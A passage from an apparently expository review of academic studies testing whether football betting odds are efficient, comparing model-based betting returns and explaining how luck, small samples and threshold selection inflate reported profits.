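Their match-result profits had the same weakness as those of 1995–96. Constantinou, Fenton and Neil point out in *pi-football* that the model was profitable only at very high discrepancies, on small numbers of bets and against an unnamed bookmaker. The second profit is also not independent confirmation of the first, because Dixon worked on both studies, both used a Poisson model, and the later study's odds include those of 1995–96.

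Dixon and Pope also looked for arbitrage, which means backing every possible result with different bookmakers to profit whatever happens. Suppose one firm offers 2.30 on the home win, another 3.60 on the draw and a third 4.00 on the away win. The inverse odds add up to 96.3%, so a bettor who divides the stake in proportion to them gains 3.9% for certain. Such a gain would prove, without a forecasting model, that at least one price was wrong. According to Constantinou and Fenton, Dixon and Pope found no such opportunities, so the case for inefficiency depended on the model.

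Exact scores were a more promising market for a goals model, because bookmakers have to set many more prices for each match. Cain, Law and Peel (2000) studied exact-score odds using Poisson models and negative binomial models, which allow goals to vary more. According to Constantinou and colleagues, the study found some odds that seemed to offer profitable bets, but only a few.

More recent evidence also suggests that exact-score odds are less accurate than match-result odds. The University of Reading's *New journal article betting markets for English Premier League results and scorelines* announces a study of two Premier League seasons by Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams. They found a significant favourite-longshot bias in exact-score odds but not generally in match-result odds. A standard goals model also gave better score probabilities than those implied by the odds.

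Better probabilities do not necessarily produce a profit, because the bets depend heavily on the details of the model. In the earlier example, the low-score correction cut the probability of a 1–0 home win from 10.8% to 9.6%. At odds of 10.00, a bettor using the independent Poisson model would back that score, but one using the corrected model would not.

### Profits at the start and end of the season

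Asimakopoulos and Goddard (2004), in *Forecasting football results and the efficiency of fixed-odds betting*, forecast results instead of goals, using an ordered probit model. The model places each match on a single scale that runs from an away win through a draw to a home win. It calculates a score from the information available and adds a normally distributed random term. Two cut-off points divide the scale into the three results.

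Suppose the cut-off points are −0.63 and 0.12 and the model gives a match a score of zero. The probabilities are then about 45% for a home win, 28% for a draw and 26% for an away win. If the score rises to 0.2, perhaps because the home side has more at stake, the probabilities become 53%, 26% and 20%. A change in this one score changes all three probabilities, and the model needs no assumption about how teams score goals.

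Asimakopoulos and Goddard estimated the model from ten years of English league results. Besides past results, it included whether a match mattered for the final league positions, whether the teams were still in cup competitions, and the distance between their home towns. They called the exercise a weak-form test, but Vlastakis and colleagues object that it was a semi-strong test because the model used public information other than odds.

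Constantinou and colleagues report that the strategy lost 10.5% overall in the 1999 and 2000 seasons, about as much as random bets would have lost at the margins of the time. But before tax, it earned 3.1% and 1.5% at the start of the two seasons and 8% at the end.

End-of-season odds might be wrong because some teams have more to play for than others. In April and May, a team trying to avoid relegation may face one that can neither win anything nor go down. Both teams were probably trying hard in their earlier matches, so their past results understate the difference in motivation. If a bookmaker ignored this difference in the example above, the odds would imply a home-win probability of 45% when the true figure was 53%. A bet on the home team would then earn about 5%, even after a 12% overround. If the bookmaker allowed for half of the effect, the same bet would lose 3.5%, so the profit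 depends on the bookmaker missing most of it.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In the 1980s, Pope and Peel simulated bets on the recommendations of newspaper experts and found no abnormal returns. Constantinou and colleagues note, however, that the recommendations seemed more valuable towards the end of the season, which fits the idea that bookmakers neglected something late in the season. By contrast, Harville's 1980 study of American football, discussed in Altmann's thesis, found that the bookmakers' forecasts were better than the model's at the start and end of the season and worse in the middle. The suggested reason was that the model used only scores, while bookmakers also considered how much late matches mattered to each team. A model that allows for motivation might remove the bookmakers' advantage, but the American bookmakers, at least, do not seem to have overlooked motivation.

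The start-of-season profit is harder to explain, because odds compilers, unlike a model based on past results, can allow for summer changes of manager and players. Constantinou and Fenton point out that a later study by Forrest, Goddard and Simmons also found a statistical model beating the odds at the start of the season, though the model always fell behind later in the season. Goddard worked on both studies and their seasons overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

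The profits could also come from dividing the season into parts and noticing which ones did well. Suppose a strategy places 200 bets a month at odds of 3.00 and loses 10% on average. Each month has about a 15% chance of showing a profit, so a ten-month season has about an 80% chance of including at least one profitable month. The end of the season was a less arbitrary choice than most because the model included a variable for the importance of each match. But if both ends of the season were profitable, the middle must have been worse than the overall figure. If each end accounted for a tenth of the bets, the rest lost about 14%, more than random betting would. Either the model did unusually badly in mid-season or part of the difference between the periods is chance.

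### The studies that lost

*Odd-setters as forecasters* (Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, 2005) made a much larger comparison, between the forecasts of an ordered probit model and those implied by five bookmakers' odds. It covered nearly 10,000 English matches over five seasons from 1998 to 2003. The model used many of the same variables as the earlier one and drew on fifteen seasons of results.

At first the model forecast slightly better than the odds, but by the end the odds were better. Adding the odds to the model improved its forecasts, so the odds contained information that the model lacked. An earlier test on newspaper tipsters had found no such improvement, according to Graham Kendall, an academic who reviewed the paper on a personal website. Forrest and colleagues suggest that growing competition between bookmakers made inaccurate odds more costly. Online bookmakers had begun to take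 customers from high-street betting shops. According to Vlastakis and colleagues, British firms moved offshore to escape betting tax until the government abolished it.

Later accounts disagree on how much the model's bets lost. Constantinou and colleagues report losses of 10% to 12% depending on the bookmaker, and 6.6% at the best odds available. But Constantinou and Fenton, in a corrected version of their paper, give 10% to 12% as the bookmakers' margins and 6.6% as the lowest margin obtainable by combining different bookmakers' odds. The second account is probably right, because it agrees better with Kendall, who says that indiscriminate betting lost about 12%. Backing the outcome with the highest expected return under the model in each match lost 0.2%.

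If that last figure is correct, it is some of the best evidence that the odds left out public information, even though it is not a profit. With one bet on each of nearly 10,000 matches, luck would typically move the average return by only one or two percentage points, far less than the gap between 0.2% and 12%. Part of the gap may come from using the best odds, which alone would cut a random bettor's loss to about 6%, but the rest would still be too large for chance. The market would then be statistically inefficient but economically efficient, because the margin offset the model's potential gain almost exactly. However, the figure comes from a summary, and the paper's own abstract reports only that the model failed to outperform the odds-setters.

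Graham and Stott (2008) tested Dixon and Coles's betting rule on later matches, played in the Premier League between 2004 and 2006. They made forecasts with an ordered probit model and bet at William Hill's odds. Constantinou and colleagues report that these bets lost money at every threshold, with losses of between 2.5% and 15% of stakes. William Hill's overround in 2005–06 was 12.5%, so a random bettor would have lost about 11%. The model recovered most of the bookmaker's margin at the best threshold but did no better than random betting at the worst.

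Graham and Stott also built a second model from past odds, to compare the bookmaker's opinion of each team with a rating based on results. According to Constantinou and Fenton, the two did not differ significantly and the bookmaker's prices were rational, apart from some systematic biases that Graham and Stott could not explain. Graham and Stott wryly explained the lack of successful models in the literature by saying of such a model, "if it was successful, it would not have been published". People who can beat the bookmaker have good reason to keep their methods private, which would make published models look less profitable than the best private ones. Researchers may also be more inclined to publish a profit than a loss, which would make published models look more profitable than models in general.

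The dates of these studies suggest that any weakness in the odds did not last. The profits come mostly from odds of the 1990s, and the larger tests that failed to make money begin in 1998. Competition may have forced bookmakers to correct their mistakes, or the early profits may have been mostly luck. The comparison by Forrest and colleagues supports the first explanation, because it tracks the accuracy of forecasts over thousands of matches rather than a handful of winning bets. But it starts two years after the 1995–96 season, so it cannot show how accurate the odds were then. A real weakness in the odds of the 1990s is plausible, but the evidence comes from small samples.

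## The case that the odds are still wrong: studies of the online market

The early studies tested their models against a handful of bookmakers, most of them with overrounds of 10% to 12%. By 2010 bettors could compare the prices of dozens of online firms, and margins had roughly halved. Boshnakov and colleagues found an average overround of 5.5% on Premier League match results in the second halves of the ten seasons to 2016. At that overround, a bet on a result with an implied probability of 45%, once the overround is removed, breaks even if the true probability is 47.5%. The bookmaker's estimate therefore has to be 2.5 points too low for the bet to break even, compared with more than five points for Dixon and Coles.

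Data also became easier to get. The website Football-Data offers free past results and odds from several bookmakers, and most of the studies in this section use it. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) drew 90,014 matches from it, from the 2012 to 2024 seasons. But researchers have tested many models on the same few Premier League seasons, so the profits they report are not independent pieces of evidence.

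Researchers also have to choose between average odds and best odds. Constantinou and colleagues used the highest odds among 26 to 49 firms for each match of 2011–12. In 70 of the 380 matches, these odds allowed arbitrage, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.57%. Dixon and Pope had found no such matches between 1993 and 1996. A bettor who picks at random therefore loses very little at the best odds, and a model can show a profit with only slight skill or luck. At average odds, random betting loses 5% or more, so a profit there is much stronger evidence that the market as a whole was wrong.

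Competition should have removed the bookmakers' worst mistakes, but some errors might survive. Angelini and De Angelis (2016), in *PARX model for football matches predictions*, argue that odds often reflect where customers place their money instead of the true probabilities. Bookmakers may also set their odds to exploit bettors' fondness for favourites and local teams. If so, a model that ignores popularity could find bets whose odds are too high, even when many firms compete.

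### Forecasts published before each match

The profits of Constantinou and colleagues are unusually well documented because they published their forecasts online before each match. Their model is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, which lets an analyst combine data with personal judgement. It does not use the Poisson distribution.

The network estimated how many points each team should have at the end of the season, using its results so far and its totals in the previous five seasons. A member of the research team, a football fan but not an expert on the league, entered opinions about missing players, fatigue and motivation, and the network adjusted the estimates. It then assigned each team to one of 14 ranks by expected points and looked up how matches between teams of those ranks had ended since 1993. Any team expected to get 85 points therefore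 had the same chances against any team expected to get 62.

They tested two simple rules with equal stakes. The first was to place one bet per match, on the result where the model's probability exceeded the market's by the most. This led to 379 bets and a return of 4.0%. The second was to bet on every result to which the model gave a higher probability than the market did, which led to 575 bets and a return of 8.3%.

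They put the chance of ending the season with a loss at 31% for the single-bet rule and 8% for the other rule. These figures assume that the model's 2011–12 results reflected its true ability, so they do not measure how easily luck could have produced the profits. Over bets like these, a bettor with no skill who broke even on average at the best odds would beat the single-bet return about three times in ten and the other return about one time in ten.

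The profit also came from very few teams. Under the single-bet rule, matches involving Liverpool earned 1.76 times the total profit, so the other 342 matches together lost money. Under the other rule, Liverpool's matches supplied about three quarters of the profit. Constantinou and colleagues conclude that odds follow a club's "trademark" more than its performance, and Liverpool did take only 10 points from their last 10 matches. Such a bias is plausible, but in any season some famous club will disappoint, and a model that happens to rate it low will profit by betting against it. The same model overrated Chelsea for two thirds of the season and lost money on their matches.

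A second season helps separate a real advantage from luck. The table shows the single-bet rule's results for the 2011–12 model and for the more complicated network used in 2010–11. The gap is the difference between the model's probability and the market's.

| Minimum gap | Bets, 2010–11 | Return | Bets, 2011–12 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 378 | +1.5% | 379 | +4.0% |
| 5 points | 169 | +8.4% | 193 | +6.0% |
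| 8 points | 84 | +10.0% | 129 | +11.8% |
| 11 points | 41 | +35.6% | 84 | −3.3% |
| 13 points | 15 | −30.7% | 53 | −32.1% |

The two seasons broadly agree up to a gap of 8 points. The return on stakes tended to rise with the threshold, and the only losses were small ones in 2010–11, at gaps of 1 and 2 points. A real but modest advantage would produce this pattern. Losses at the largest gaps would also make sense if the model has missed something in those matches. Constantinou and colleagues explain these losses differently, saying that bets at such gaps are often on outsiders and that fifty bets are too few to judge them.

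The most profitable threshold in 2010–11 was 11 points, with a gain of 35.6%. A bettor who chose it for that reason would have lost 3.3% the next year. Even within 2010–11, raising the threshold to 12 points removed 16 bets, nine of them winners, and turned the gain into a loss of 27.8%.

### Team ratings at the best odds

A simpler method also made money at the best odds. Constantinou and Fenton (2013), in *Determining the level of ability of football teams by dynamic ratings*, gave every team two "pi-ratings", one for home and one for away matches, and used them to calculate an expected goal difference for each match. If a team does better than expected, its rating rises, even if it loses. The size of the change depends on the logarithm of the error, so winning by six goals instead of five makes little difference. A home result also changes the team's away rating, by 70% as much. They estimated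 probabilities from how earlier matches with a similar rating gap had ended.

One study used a rating model to bet £1 on one result in almost every match of the five Premier League seasons from 2007 to 2012. The 1,887 bets earned £57.62, a return of 3.1%. They made money in three seasons and lost £33.69 and £24.62 in the other two. The test is cleaner than most because the betting rule had no threshold to tune and the speed at which ratings change was set using matches from before the test. But the profit is small enough that a bettor who broke even on average would do as well about one time in five.

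Hvattum and Arntzen (2010) had less success with Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, more if the win was a surprise. They found the ratings useful for summarising past results, but forecasts based on them were considerably less accurate than the odds and lost money over many seasons under various betting strategies. Constantinou and Fenton tested two versions of the Elo system on the same 1,900 matches they used for the pi-ratings, and both did much worse than the pi-ratings. Since the two kinds of rating use much the same information, a profit from one and losses from the other suggest that any advantage over the odds was slim.

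### Large profits at average odds

Boshnakov and colleagues reported profits that a slim advantage cannot explain. They fitted their models to four and a half seasons of results, forecast the next week's matches, then moved the window forward a week and repeated the process. They forecast 1,140 matches, all in the second halves of six Premier League seasons. They used the average odds, so their profits do not depend on finding the bookmaker with the best odds.

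They bet when the value ratio exceeded 1.038 and used the Kelly formula to set each stake as a fraction of one unit. The formula usually gives a small fraction, so hundreds of bets add up to only about 60 units staked.

| Model | Market | Bets | Units staked | Profit in units | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull with copula | Match result | 612 | 65.8 | 13.95 | +21.2% |
| Independent Poisson | Match result | 675 | 62.5 | 7.44 | +11.9% |
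| Weibull with copula | Over/under 2.5 goals | 356 | 37.9 | 5.88 | +15.5% |
| Independent Poisson | Over/under 2.5 goals | 377 | 46.8 | 4.12 | +8.8% |

If these figures reflect real skill, the case against efficiency is very strong, because even a model as simple as Maher's beat the average bookmaker by a wide margin. Luck would not easily explain the Weibull result. Boshnakov and colleagues bootstrapped the profit on match results, as Dixon and Coles had done, and the 95% interval stayed above zero. The staking rule did not create the profit, since equal stakes earned 23.4%, more than Kelly stakes did.

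However, the threshold of 1.038 was chosen using 120 matches from weeks 20 and 21 of all six seasons, then tested on the other 1,020. A bet in the first season therefore used a setting that depended partly on results from five years later. The test was not fully out-of-sample, though the effect is probably limited because only one number was chosen this way and the test used different matches.

The size of the profit is harder to explain. The Weibull model won 51% of its bets on match results. With equal stakes and a return of 23.4%, its average winning bet must have paid about 2.42, and at those odds it needed to win only about 41% of its bets to break even. If the 51% reflected the true chances, the average odds would have been wrong by ten percentage points on as many as three matches in five. The Poisson model won only 43% of its bets, although the two models fitted past scores almost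 equally well. Such different win rates from such similar forecasts suggest that the return on 66 units is a poor measure of how good the model is.

Koopman and Lit (2015) also used a goals model. They let each team's attacking and defensive strength change randomly over time and allowed the two teams' scores to depend on each other. They reported a significant positive return from betting on the 2010–11 and 2011–12 Premier League seasons. Constantinou and colleagues made their profits in the same two seasons, so the two studies together provide little evidence about other matches.

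### An autoregressive model with few bets

Angelini and De Angelis reported the highest returns. In their Poisson autoregression, a team's expected goals depend on its own recent scoring and on how many goals the opponent usually concedes. They estimated one equation for the home team using only its home matches, and another for the away team using only its away matches. They assumed that the two scores were independent.

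Their example is Aston Villa against Chelsea on 15 March 2014. The equation for Villa added 0.31 times the four goals Villa had scored three home matches earlier to 0.51 times the 1.09 goals Chelsea conceded on average away. This gave Villa 1.81 expected goals, and Chelsea's equation gave 1.58. The model therefore put Villa's chance of winning at 43.5%, while the average odds of 6.80 implied less than 15%. The value ratio was 2.96, and Villa won 1–0.

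The bet made money, but the forecast behind it was weak. More than two thirds of Villa's expected goals came from a single high-scoring match several weeks earlier, and there is no obvious reason for that match to count so much more than the two after it. The bet's profit of 5.80 units was nearly a quarter of the season's total.

The strategy was to back the most likely result in each match if its value ratio exceeded one. This returned 43.3% on 56 bets in 2013–14 and 45.0% on 48 bets in 2014–15. With a minimum value ratio of 1.3, the returns were 76% on 14 bets and 124% on 12 bets.

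The basic strategy had no threshold to tune, but the researchers made other choices after seeing how the bets turned out. They tried several measures of the opponent's strength and kept the one that gave the best betting return. They also left out the last month of each season because it often lost money. A bettor in 2013 could not have known to do either. Leaving out the last month is especially awkward because Asimakopoulos and Goddard had made their best profits at the end of the season. If researchers can include that period when it is profitable and drop it when it is not, a profit is weak evidence that the odds are wrong.

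### Using the odds as an input

Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018), in *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores*, built a Poisson model that includes bookmakers' odds. They calculated the mean number of goals for each team that would reproduce the probabilities implied by the odds. For the odds of 2.10, 3.40 and 3.60 in the earlier example, those means are about 1.31 for the home side and 0.93 for the away side. Each team's expected goals are then a weighted average of this mean and one estimated from past scores, with the weights estimated from the data.

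In the worked match, past scores gave means of 1.6 and 1.1, and the home bet had a value ratio of 1.028. If the model gives equal weight to the odds, the means become about 1.46 and 1.02, the probability of a home win falls from 49.0% to 47.3%, and the value ratio drops to 0.99, so the model no longer bets. Including the odds makes a model's betting more cautious, which should protect it from its worst errors.

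Egidi and colleagues fitted the model to nine seasons of the top divisions of England, Germany, Italy and Spain, and tested it on the 2016–17 season. They either bet one unit on the result with the highest expected return or varied the stake as Rue and Salvesen had done. They reported high returns in all four leagues at each of seven bookmakers.

They call these returns "expected profits", though, so it matters how they calculated them. If they used the model's own probabilities, a profit would follow automatically, because the rule selects the bets the model rates highest. Actual winnings would be better evidence, but over a single season in each league they could still be due largely to luck.

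The forecasts themselves were no better than the odds. On average, the model gave the result that occurred a probability of 43.5% in the Premier League, against 45.2% for one bookmaker-based method, and it also trailed that method in the other three leagues. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italy's Serie A, criticises a similar design, in which researchers feed odds to a model and credit it for coming close to the bookmaker's accuracy. If a model starts with the market's forecast and produces a worse one, it has lost information along the way. To show that the odds are wrong, a model has to add information that the odds do not already contain.

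### Thirteen seasons at both kinds of odds

Constantinou (2020), in *Asian Handicap football betting with Rating-based Hybrid Bayesian Networks*, ran the longest of these tests, on the Premier League from 2006 to 2019. The model uses the difference between the teams' pi-ratings to estimate possession, then shots, then shots on target, then goals. Constantinou placed one-unit bets at both average and best odds and reported the return at every threshold for the gap, defined here as the model's probability minus 1/odds. Any bet with a gap above zero therefore has a positive expected profit according to the model.

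| Minimum gap | Bets at average odds | Return | Bets at best odds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4,334 | −9.0% | 4,938 | −1.2% |
| 2 points | 3,109 | −6.4% | 4,305 | −3.2% |
| 5 points | 1,699 | −2.8% | 2,553 | +2.6% |
| 8 points | 814 | +5.5% | 1,345 | +7.4% |
| 9 points | 612 | +2.4% | 1,049 | +16.9% |
| 11 points | 320 | −1.5% | 608 | +7.3% |

Without a threshold, the model lost about 9% at average odds, which is no better than random betting. With a threshold of 2 points, it still lost 6.4% on more than 3,000 bets. Boshnakov and colleagues also bet at average odds with a similarly low threshold, and made 21.2% on 612 bets. The leagues are the same and the seasons overlap, so at least one of these results must depend more on the model or the sample than on the odds.

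The returns improve as the gap grows, as they should if the model had some information that the odds lacked. The 16.9% return on 1,049 bets at the best odds is the most impressive, because luck alone would typically move the return by only about five points. But lowering the threshold from 9 points to 8 adds 296 bets that lost 26%. At average odds, the bets between 8 and 9 points earned 15%. A real advantage would not switch so abruptly between heavy losses and large gains, so some of the 16.9% is probably luck in where the threshold fell.

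Constantinou also recommends that researchers stop reporting the return from the most profitable threshold for each season, as studies of a single season often do. Picking the best threshold every season would return 13.0% at average odds, compared with 5.5% for the most profitable fixed threshold. But the best threshold moved between 0 and 10 points from season to season, and nobody can predict it before the season starts. In 2007–08 and 2009–10, every threshold that left at least 30 bets lost money at average odds. Even the fixed threshold uses hindsight, because it was chosen for its results over all 13 seasons.

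The forecasts used some hindsight too. The ratings before each match came only from earlier results, but Constantinou estimated the links between possession, shots and goals from up to ten seasons, including later ones, and left out only the match being forecast. This matters little if the links hardly change over time. As evidence that they don't, forecasts for 2006–09, which were not among those ten seasons, were about as accurate as the rest. A large distortion from this source is therefore unlikely, but the evidence doesn't rule out distortion from the choice of threshold.

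### Other kinds of bet

The same study compared match-result bets with the Asian handicap, which gives the weaker team a head start in goals so that both sides have roughly an even chance. On 12 May 2019, Liverpool had a 1.5-goal handicap against Wolverhampton Wanderers and won 2–0, so a handicap bet on Liverpool paid out. With a whole-goal handicap, the adjusted score can be a draw, and the bookmaker then refunds the stake.

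The handicap is a demanding test because so much money is bet on it. Constantinou cites an estimate that Asian bookmakers take more than 70% of football betting turnover. Bookmakers' margins on the handicap can also be lower. For the Liverpool match, average handicap odds of 1.91 and 1.95 give an overround of 3.6%, against 4.5% for the match result.

The model made little profit in the handicap market. Without a threshold, 3,914 bets lost 3.9% at average odds, and 4,703 bets broke even at the best odds. The largest total profit at the best odds came at a gap of 10 points, where 1,080 bets returned 2.9%. Constantinou concludes that the handicap market shares the inefficiencies of the match-result market, but a profit that small could be luck. There were larger returns at higher gaps, such as 43% at 25 points, but that figure comes from only 27 bets.

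The market for more or fewer than 2.5 goals looks more promising. Boshnakov and colleagues reported profits there, and in 2020 Wheatcroft published *A profitable model for predicting the over/under market in football*. Bookmakers have fewer customers for these bets than for bets on match results, and the prices may get less scrutiny. But Boshnakov and colleagues found an average overround of 6.0%, slightly more than on match results, so the prices would have to be more inaccurate for a bettor to profit.

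### Comparing the tests

Few of these researchers recorded their forecasts before the matches. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a comparison of language models' forecasts for that year's World Cup, sets a stricter standard. It uses odds with a recorded time for all 104 matches, and compares the closing odds with forecasts made two hours before kick-off. Its organisers considered five classical football models as further baselines, including a Dixon and Coles model, but left them all out because the models lacked exact timing, a record of where each forecast came from or a faithful way to reproduce it. Among the betting studies above, the forecasts of Constantinou and colleagues come closest to that standard. However, a World Cup is too short to test a betting strategy, because with one bet per match at odds of 3, luck alone would typically move the return by 14 percentage points.

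The table lists the main results. The highest returns come from the smallest samples. The three tests with more than 1,500 bets and no minimum gap returned between −9.0% and +3.1%. Where a study tried several thresholds, the table gives the return without a threshold. For the longest test, it also gives the return at the threshold with the largest total profit.

| Study | Seasons | Bets | Odds used | Return | Threshold fixed in advance? |
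|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hvattum and Arntzen, Elo ratings | Several | Several strategies | Published odds | Loss | Several strategies tried |
| Constantinou and Fenton, pi-ratings | 2007–12 | 1,887 | Best | +3.1% | Yes: no minimum gap |
| Constantinou and colleagues, one bet per match | 2011–12 | 379 | Best | +4.0% | No minimum gap; 15 others also reported |
| Constantinou and colleagues, every favoured result | 2011–12 | 575 | Best | +8.3% | No minimum gap; 15 others also reported |
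| Koopman and Lit | 2010–12 | Depends on threshold | Bookmakers' odds | Positive | Several tried |
| Boshnakov and colleagues, Weibull with copula | Second halves of six seasons to 2016 | 612 | Average | +21.2% | No: set on 120 matches from the same seasons |
| Boshnakov and colleagues, independent Poisson | Same | 675 | Average | +11.9% | No: same threshold |
| Angelini and De Angelis | 2013–14 | 56 | Average | +43.3% | No minimum gap, but other choices made after seeing returns |
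| Angelini and De Angelis | 2014–15 | 48 | Average | +45.0% | Same |
| Egidi and colleagues | 2016–17, four leagues | One per match | Each of seven firms | Positive "expected profits" | No threshold |
| Constantinou, match result | 2006–19 | 4,334 | Average | −9.0% | No minimum gap |
| Constantinou, match result | 2006–19 | 814 | Average | +5.5% | No: most profitable of those tried |
| Constantinou, match result | 2006–19 | 4,938 | Best | −1.2% | No minimum gap |
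| Constantinou, match result | 2006–19 | 1,049 | Best | +16.9% | No: most profitable of those tried |
| Constantinou, Asian handicap | 2006–19 | 1,080 | Best | +2.9% | No: most profitable of those tried |

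## The case that the profits are chance and selection

The highest returns in the online studies came from the fewest bets. Luck would produce the same pattern, because a few lucky wins can raise the average return much more over 50 bets than over 5,000. If researchers also try many strategies and mostly report the ones that worked, many published studies could show profits even if nobody could beat the odds.

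### How many bets it takes to rule out luck

At fair odds, with no margin for the bookmaker, a bet breaks even on average. A 1-unit bet at fair odds of 3.0 gains 2 units one time in three and otherwise loses 1, so the standard deviation of the result is 1.41 units. (At any fair odds it is the square root of the net odds.) Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of bets gives the standard error of the return, the typical distance between the return on those bets and the long-run return. At odds of 3.0 the standard error is 20 percentage points after 50 bets and 6.3 points after 500.

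Researchers usually call a return significant at the 5% level if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, because a strategy with no true profit would get a return that far from zero, in either direction, by luck only about one time in twenty. The table shows how many bets a strategy with a true profit of 5% needs for its expected return to be two standard errors above zero.

| Fair odds | Standard deviation of one bet | Standard error after 50 bets | After 500 bets | Bets needed for a true 5% profit |
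|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.71 | 10.0 points | 3.2 points | 800 |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 14.1 points | 4.5 points | 1,600 |
| 3.00 | 1.41 | 20.0 points | 6.3 points | 3,200 |
| 5.00 | 2.00 | 28.3 points | 8.9 points | 6,400 |
| 10.00 | 3.00 | 42.4 points | 13.4 points | 14,400 |

A Premier League season has 380 matches, so 3,200 bets would take more than eight seasons at one bet per match. Even then, the strategy would have an even chance of passing the test, since its return would fall below the expected one about half the time. It would need about 6,300 bets for an 80% chance. Rules based on the value ratio need the most bets, because they favour outsiders, and returns on outsiders vary the most.

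Rue and Salvesen's results allow a rough check of whether their profits could be due to chance. If they had staked the same amount on every bet, their 15 winners out of 48 and profit of 39.6% in the Premier League would imply average winning odds of about 4.5. The standard error would be 27 percentage points, putting the profit about 1.5 standard errors above zero. A bettor who broke even on average would do as well about one time in ten. In Division 1, the winning odds averaged about 3.7, and the profit of 54% is about 2.7 standard errors above zero. A break-even bettor would do as well less than one time in a hundred.

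Both figures make the model look slightly better than they should. Winning bets tend to have shorter odds than losing ones, so the odds on all the bets were probably longer than these, and the standard errors larger. Rue and Salvesen also varied their stakes, which makes the result depend more on the biggest bets. The Division 1 profit is still hard to explain by luck alone, unless they or others tried many similar strategies.

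The significance of the profits also depends on the baseline. If random bets at Intertops lost 10%, the two profits were 1.9 and 3.3 standard errors above the return from random betting. In that case, they are stronger evidence of statistical inefficiency, meaning that the model contained information missing from the odds, than of the model's ability to make money.

### Comparing a profit with random bets

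A researcher can also measure luck by simulation, without assuming equal stakes or average odds. In *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, Wunderlich and Memmert (2020) repeatedly drew a given number of random bets on real matches and calculated the return at the recorded odds. The share of these random strategies that matched or beat a given return works like a p-value, the probability of doing at least that well by luck alone.

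Wunderlich (2022), in *Sports forecasting*, reports that in women's tennis a return of 10% over 100 bets, or 15% over 50, was not enough to rule out luck at the 5% level. Wunderlich and Memmert ran the same test on football and American football and found that the risk of a lucky profit depends on the sport and the dataset. Wunderlich suggests that the size of the bookmaker's margin and the presence of outsiders at long odds explain the variation.

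Betting returns should be noisier in football than in tennis, because a match has three possible results instead of two and the odds are longer. The next table gives a rough football version of the test for bets at odds of about 3.0. It shows the return that one random bettor in twenty would beat, assuming an expected loss of 5% of stakes at average odds and no expected loss at the best odds.

| Number of bets | At average odds | At best odds |
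|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 33% |
| 100 | 18% | 23% |
| 500 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 7% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 5% |

At average odds, any profit on 2,000 bets would be unusual, because the bookmaker's margin would normally have produced a clear loss by then. At the best odds, luck can plausibly explain a profit over many more bets. The pi-ratings' 3.1% profit on 1,887 bets at the best odds is within the range that luck could produce. Constantinou's 16.9% on 1,049 bets is far outside it, but it comes from the most profitable of many thresholds, and the table is calculated as if the researcher had looked at only one strategy.

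Wunderlich recommends that anyone who reports a betting return also report the chance that random bets would have matched it. Few of the football studies give this figure. *Delusions of Expertise* (Browne, Rockloff and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar simulation to estimate what return a horse-racing bettor in Australia would need as evidence of skill.

### How selection produces profits

The simplest kind of selection is choosing the threshold after seeing the returns. Suppose a researcher tries ten rules, each on its own 100 bets at fair odds of 3.0, and none has any real advantage. On average, the best of the ten will show a profit of 22%. Thresholds applied to the same matches overlap, so the best of ten thresholds would gain less from luck than the best of ten separate rules, but its return would still be overstated. The remedy is to test the chosen threshold on new matches. When Milliner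 and colleagues did so, their 67% return fell to about zero.

Researchers can also try different models, leagues and markets. Two models, five leagues and two kinds of bet give 20 strategies. If none has a real advantage and each independently has a 5% chance of showing a significant profit, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The actual chance would be lower because the results would be partly related, since two goals models fitted to the same scores pick many of the same bets.

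The bookmaker's margin makes significant profits by chance less likely. If each of the 20 strategies loses 5% on average, the chance that at least one shows a significant profit falls to about 13% with 500 bets each. With 50 bets each it is still about 43%, because a 5% expected loss is small compared with a standard error of 20 points. Small samples are therefore the most vulnerable to selection as well as to luck.

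Selection also occurs when researchers use later results to tune earlier bets. A researcher might choose a forgetting rate or a threshold based on returns over ten seasons, then report the profit for each of those seasons. Each season's profit then includes some of the luck that made that choice look best. Boshnakov et al. and Constantinou both used some later information, but it probably explains little of their profits.

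Splitting the data by date solves this problem within one study but not across studies. If a method made money on the Premier League from 2007 to 2012, other researchers may refine it and test the new version on the same seasons. Even if they don't use those seasons' results directly, they chose the method because it had already made money on them. Vandenbruaene and colleagues found this kind of overlap in research on American sports, where a follow-up study might cover 1970 to 1995 after the first covered 1970 to 1985.

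Selection can happen even if every researcher follows good practice. For example, 20 research groups might each test one strategy, with the rule fixed in advance, and only the group that finds a profit might publish. Its p-value is correct for the one test it describes, but readers cannot adjust for the other 19 because they do not know about them. A profit has as many chances to arise by luck as if one researcher had tested 20 strategies, and the unreported tests are harder to detect.

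### What happened to 628 betting strategies

The largest collection of tested strategies is the 628 that Vandenbruaene and colleagues gathered from 46 papers on point-spread betting, mostly on American football and basketball, with some on Australian football. The strategies were rules of thumb, such as backing the home team, the underdog, or a team that had just had a week off. A bettor needs to win 52.4% of such bets to make money.

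More than half of the 628 strategies were profitable in their own samples. By the usual standard for a single test, 18% had a win rate significantly different from 50%, and 7% made a significant profit. Taken one at a time, the papers are therefore respectable evidence that these markets are inefficient.

The usual standard assumes one test, however, so Vandenbruaene and colleagues adjusted it for the number of tests. The best-known adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 628 tests, a result would have to be 3.95 standard errors from zero. That is too strict, because many of the strategies are nearly identical. For example, one backs home underdogs in the National Basketball Association (NBA) when the head start is 8.5 points, and another does so when it is 9. The researchers therefore reduced the list to 85 more distinct strategies and tried three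 adjustments, all of which required a result at least three standard errors from zero. The Bonferroni threshold would be above three even if researchers had only ever run 20 tests.

No strategy was significantly profitable at three standard errors. About 3% still differed significantly from a coin toss, so some biases look real. For example, underdogs beat the spread more than half the time in 20 of the 22 tests of simply betting on them. But the advantage was generally too small to cover the bookmaker's margin, so the market is statistically inefficient but economically efficient.

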